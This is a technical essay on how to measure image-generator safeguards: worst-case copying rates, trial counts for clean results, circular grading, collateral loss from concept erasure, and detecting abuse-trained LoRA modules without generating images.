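A safeguard against copying should be judged by its worst result for any single work. Suppose a generator copies one of 10,000 protected photographs every time somebody types its caption, and never copies the others. With one test per photograph, the average failure rate is 0.01%, although that one photograph has no protection. In a real case, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of Books3 overall but most of a Harry Potter book. A useful test gives the rate for every work, the highest rate, and the number of works whose rate is above some limit.

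Concept erasure can also fail much more often for some objects than it does on average. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. With the erasure method Receler, the object still appeared in 15.0% of pictures on average, but the rate was 2.0% for dogs and 50.7% for automobiles.

For a category such as gore, an average over many varied prompts makes more sense, because no particular gory picture has an owner who might complain. But each category should have its own average. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues tested the erasure method ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six kinds of toxic prompt. The overall share of safe pictures rose from 52.7% to 64.2%. For sexual prompts it rose from 39.1% to 72.7%, but for violent ones only from 42.8% to 45.8%, so ESD would barely help an operator worried about violence.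 Results should also be separated by severity, since leaving out mild pictures lowered Giakoumoglou and colleagues' rate for hate speech far more than their rate for gore.

People also have to check the labels. Li and colleagues had two annotators separately judge each of the 68,000 images in their dataset and brought in a third whenever the two disagreed.

The choice of prompts can make a safeguard look better than it is. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, define a prompt's effectiveness as the share of its pictures that turn out harmful when an unprotected model draws it several times. Most prompts in I2P, a widely used test set, have low effectiveness, so a safeguard can pass most of these tests by doing nothing. Ren and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of harmful pictures that a safeguard removes:

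1 − n_after/n_before.

If an unprotected model produces 200 harmful pictures from 1,000 prompts and a protected one produces 150, the safeguard has prevented only a quarter of the harmful pictures, even though a 15% failure rate may sound tolerable.

A test of whether a safeguard protects a person's likeness needs an identification rate, which is how often viewers or a face recogniser still recognise the person. It also has to include requests that the safeguard should allow, because a safeguard that refused to draw anybody would get a perfect score on identification alone.

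| Request | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| A stranger asks for her at the beach | Block |
| She asks for the same picture, with her consent on record | Allow |
| A user asks for another woman with the same name, who has agreed | Allow |
| A woman who looks like her edits her own photograph | Allow |

A name filter gets the first row right and the next two wrong. A face matcher may get the second and fourth rows wrong. The benchmarks described below test whether a celebrity still appears, and some also test whether the model can still depict other celebrities, but none includes namesakes or a record of consent.

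### How many trials a clean result needs

Suppose a tester tries n times to get a copy of a protected photograph and never succeeds. If the true chance of a copy is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the generator may still return a copy once in 100 requests. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for memorised passages, the tester needs 3,000 clean trials.

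Clean trials for one work reveal little about another, so testing 10,000 protected works at 300 trials each requires 3 million outputs. A work that the system copies in 1% of outputs still has about a 5% chance of showing no copies in 300 trials. If the system copied all 10,000 works at that rate, about 490 of them would show no copies. To be 95% sure that the system copies no work on the list 1% of the time or more, the tester needs about 1,200 clean trials per work, or 12 million in total.

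Pooling the works takes fewer trials but only bounds the average leak rate. If the model is tested once on each of the 10,000 works and none leaks, the upper bound on that average is 0.03%. If four of the works each leaked half the time, the test would still miss all four about once in every 16 attempts.

Calculating extraction probabilities avoids much of this sampling, but testers of closed products usually can't calculate them. The 3/n rule also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts and that the matcher recognises every copy. If the matcher misses half of the copies, the upper limit on the leak rate after 300 clean trials is 2%, not 1%. This limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they look for prompts that the tester left out.

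A safeguard with a reported failure rate of zero may still fail occasionally. When Ren and colleagues erased copyrighted characters with the method MACE, their classifier found none in the test pictures, and their table gives the result as 0.0000 ± 0.0000. They estimated the margin of error by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws samples from the observed results. Because those results contained no failures, the margin had to be zero. The margins for other methods suggest that the test used several hundred pictures, too few to rule out a true failure rate of a few tenths of a per cent.

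### Graders with the same blind spots as the safeguard

Some researchers use one detector both to steer a generator and to grade the result. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a method that estimates the finished picture x̂ during denoising, computes a safety score g for it, and adjusts the embedding c of the user's prompt to raise that score:

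c ← c + ρ·∇_c g(x̂),

where ρ sets the size of the adjustment. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. The researchers then count a finished picture as safe if NudeNet detects no nudity. In one comparison, the safe share rose from 8% to as much as 92%.

Suppose the program raises g by clothing 60 out of 100 nude figures and turning the other 40 into paintings that NudeNet fails to detect as nude. The measured success rate would be 100%, but a human viewer would still find 40 nude pictures.

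There is no evidence that this happened on a large scale. Na and colleagues also report results from a second nudity classifier. Their violence test avoids circular grading because the program used CLIP to steer pictures away from the phrase "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", while GPT-4o graded them. On the generator FLUX, the share of pictures graded safe rose from 11% to 70% at the strongest setting. This is better evidence than the nudity figure, even though the improvement is smaller.

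The choice of prompts can also make a test circular. Ren and colleagues used NudeNet and Q16 to sort many of their prompts into nudity and other harm, based on the pictures the prompts produced, and then used the same two classifiers to grade the safeguards. A prompt is therefore likely to be left out of the test if both classifiers miss the harm in its pictures. Grading with a detector that was trained on different data and was not used for steering or choosing prompts would avoid both problems, but people should still label a sample.

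Vague questions cause a different problem. To test UniForget, Jin and colleagues asked vision-language models questions like "Does the image contain any copyrighted content?" They also asked whether the image had any features related to the concept in the prompt. No model can answer the first question from the picture alone, because copyright covers most modern photographs, including ordinary ones, and a picture doesn't show who owns it or who has a licence. It is also the wrong question for celebrities, since copyright doesn't cover a face. The second question is better, but a red and blue costume is "related" to Spiderman even when somebody else wears it.

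GPT-4o and LLaVA gave different detection rates. For comic characters drawn by the unmodified FLUX dev model, the rate was 48.3% with GPT-4o as the grader and 87.1% with LLaVA. For films, LLaVA's rate was the lower of the two, at 36.5% against 43.2%, so it isn't simply the stricter grader. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such models can give inconsistent judgements. After strong pruning of FLUX schnell, the detection rate for comic characters fell by 79% with GPT-4o and by 63% with LLaVA. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size is less certain.

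In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) show a vision-language model three reference pictures of the target, then have it reason step by step about whether a new picture contains that target. Their main grader was 83.2% accurate on Disney characters and 82.5% accurate on artistic styles. For celebrities, they use a dedicated face detector with a stated accuracy of 98%.

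A grader that is 83% accurate can still make good safeguards hard to tell apart. Suppose it misses a character in 17% of the pictures that show it and reports the character in 17% of the pictures that don't. A safeguard that erased the character completely would get a measured rate of 17%, and one that still let the character appear in 5% of pictures would get about 20%. The tester can correct for this if the grader's error rates are known, but those rates may change once a safeguard has altered the pictures.

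### Benchmarks that cover several kinds of target

Ren and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether methods that work for broad harms also work for specific targets. They divide targets into general concepts (harm and nudity), which concern everybody, and specific ones (celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles), most of which matter mainly to one person or company. They tested ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For six of these, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still found the target. SEGA and SLD steer the generator as it makes a picture, and the other four change the model itself.

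| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 | 97.0 |
| SEGA | 16.9 | 53.6 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| SDD | 20.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 |
| MACE | 27.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| SLD | 31.4 | 41.7 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 53.6 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| SPM | 76.9 | 80.3 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

The ten methods rank differently from one category to another. SEGA was the best on harm but the worst on celebrities, where UCE was the best despite ranking only seventh on harm. SPM removed most celebrities but had no measurable effect on harm. MACE did fairly well in every column of the table, although the paper's text gives its share of harmful pictures as around 55%, about twice the table's figure.

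Ren and colleagues suggest that broad concepts are harder to remove because harmful prompts are varied and often indirect, whereas a prompt for a celebrity contains the celebrity's name. Across methods, results for celebrities correlated closely with results for characters (0.94), while results for harm correlated less closely with results for nudity (0.65). The researchers conclude that designers should treat broad and specific concepts separately.

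Their own results for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that two groups may not be enough. SPM left celebrities recognisable in 14.3% of pictures and characters in 100%, while SDD left celebrities recognisable in 67.9% and characters in only 32.1%. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 28, so each is probably based on just 28 pictures. Even so, the difference between SPM's 4 out of 28 for celebrities and 28 out of 28 for characters is unlikely to be due to chance, so a good result for cartoon characters is weak evidence that a method protects people.

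Results also depend on how many targets a safeguard has to suppress. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SLD left a character recognisable in 8.2% of pictures when it had one character to suppress and in 75.3% when it had 100. Ren and colleagues attribute this to SLD's single text of keywords, which becomes too long for the language encoder. SEGA handles each concept separately, and took 170 seconds to draw one picture with 50 concepts on its list. A ranking from single-target tests could therefore mislead an operator who has a long list of targets.

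Li and colleagues use three domains: fairness, toxicity and privacy. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, so copied characters and real people are grouped together. They mainly compare generators rather than safeguards, and here too the order changes between domains. SDXL came first of 15 models on toxicity, with 82.6% safe pictures, and third on privacy, with 67.2%. (Li and colleagues call it the best on privacy in the text, but their table has two models above it.) Show-o came first on privacy, with 74.2%, and tenth on toxicity. A high privacy score may only mean that a model draws celebrities badly. They tested the erasure methods only on toxicity, so their results don't show whether the order of those methods would change for people or characters.

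The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, by Moon and colleagues, covers ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property and three unsafe concepts, with 16,000 prompts for each concept. Besides erasure and picture quality, it tests translated prompts in five languages, adversarial prompts, damage to related concepts, and efficiency. None of the seven unlearning methods tested was best on every criterion. This result doesn't by itself show that the ranking of methods changes with the kind of harm.

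Weng and colleagues test whether erased everyday objects can be brought back through three kinds of input: text prompts, embeddings learned from pictures of the object, and starting noise obtained by running the denoising process backwards from such a picture. Using the starting noise resembles photo editing, which is how most private people's faces reach a generator. With full access to the model and an empty prompt, this method brought the object back in more than 92% of pictures for all three erasure methods tested. That figure overstates how much the erased model retains, because the starting noise already carries information about the picture. But it does show that a good score on text prompts is little evidence of how well a safeguard works in an editing tool.

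Such studies are hard to combine because they use different base models and settings. *eval-unlearn* (2026) describes shared software that runs different methods on one base model, calculates nine standard measures, and posts the results with all the settings on a public leaderboard. This would reduce the uncertainty about tuning, but shared measures are useful only if they show the worst cases.

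### Collateral loss that general scores miss

Removing one person or style from a model barely changes its FID or CLIP score. If ten of 30,000 ordinary test captions involve that person, and the safeguard lowers the CLIP score on those ten from 30 to 20, the average falls by about 0.003. In practice it may not fall at all, because the captions in COCO, the usual test set, describe everyday scenes and rarely name anyone.

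One score can also improve while the other worsens. When Na and colleagues applied their nudity guidance to COCO captions, the FID improved from the original model's 23.22 to 22.00, but the CLIP score worsened from 31.96 to 31.14. Neither score shows which prompts gave worse results.

*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) calls this damage interference. In one example, making a model forget George W. Bush worsened its pictures of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Forgetting the Griffon Bruxellois, a small dog breed, worsened pictures of the Affenpinscher, another small breed, but not those of the Australian Cattle Dog.

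To find such cases systematically, they propose choosing a set of people or things, editing a separate copy of the model to forget each one, and having every copy generate images of the whole set. With 50 people, this means 50 edited models and 2,450 pairs of a forgotten person and another person in the set. This takes a lot of work, but the tester doesn't have to guess in advance who else will be affected. According to Benitez Pereira and colleagues, earlier researchers assumed that damage occurs only between similar concepts and tested at most four targets, chosen for their similarity.

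Ren and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind, checking how well each method preserved 44 other celebrities after removing 1, 10 or 50. With one removed, every method except ESD left the others largely intact. With ten removed, UCE also damaged them. With 50 removed, only three methods still preserved the others well, but two of those had hardly removed anybody and the third removed people less thoroughly than competing methods. Testers therefore have to consider preservation and removal together, because a method can score well on preservation simply by removing very little.

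For the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, Moon and colleagues find a target's neighbours automatically by taking the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP places closest to it. They then check whether the edited model can still draw each one. This should work well for a character such as Mickey Mouse, whose neighbours include other familiar things, but it works less well for a person, because no dictionary lists the private individuals who resemble an actor.

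Collateral loss can also occur within a single picture. Ren and colleagues asked for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, and one method removed the fireworks along with Iron Man. They measure this loss by comparing the picture with the prompt after deleting its forbidden part. The score agreed with human preferences in about 87% of comparisons. The methods generally preserved the harmless parts of forbidden prompts less well than wholly harmless prompts, a difference that would be noticeable to a user who didn't know a character was off limits.

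### Testing without producing the material

Every test so far requires the generator to produce the forbidden output. Producing child sexual abuse imagery is illegal in many countries, including for researchers in the United States. Creţu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues instead examine how a LoRA module changes a model's internal signals, without generating a complete image (*Evaluation without Generation*, 2026).

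They load the module into its base model, feed in m samples of random noise with no prompt, and run T denoising steps. At each step t they record the signals H in selected layers, then average them:

Φ = (1/m)·Σ_j (1/T)·Σ_t H(t, noise_j).

A simple classifier learns to use the resulting lists of numbers to tell harmful modules from harmless ones. The idea is that training on a certain kind of picture shifts the model's response to noise in a recognisable direction.

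A classifier that reads the module's weights directly is simpler but easier to fool. On Civitai, modules for adult content tended to be larger than others, so such a classifier could rely on size. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled the weights to a standard size, as an uploader might do to avoid detection, the chance that a random adult module would score above a random harmless one fell from 92% to 83%. With the noise method, it rose from 92% to 94%.

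Authorised organisations enabled the researchers to test modules specialised for abuse imagery without handling any such images. The noise method caught all 18 modules for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary modules for the first two generators and 4.2% for FLUX, where security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples instead of 512. It also flagged a few per cent of the adult modules, some of which may have been trained on abuse imagery.

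Perfect detection of so few modules leaves wide uncertainty about the share that would be missed, with 95% upper bounds of about 15%, 8% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in deployment. False alarms would also be a burden. A site hosting 100,000 modules for FLUX, 100 of them harmful, would wrongly flag about 4,200, and its reviewers couldn't lawfully run a module to settle a doubtful case.

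The method detects modules trained directly on the forbidden material. It doesn't assess base models or harmful abilities that arise when users combine several harmless modules. The researchers tried only one evasion, rescaling. They also withhold how they gained access to the abuse modules, which is responsible but makes the result hard for others to check. The approach would be difficult to extend to likenesses, because the classifier needs labelled examples of the modules it must find, and nobody has a collection of modules trained on the face of one particular private person, such as a schoolteacher.
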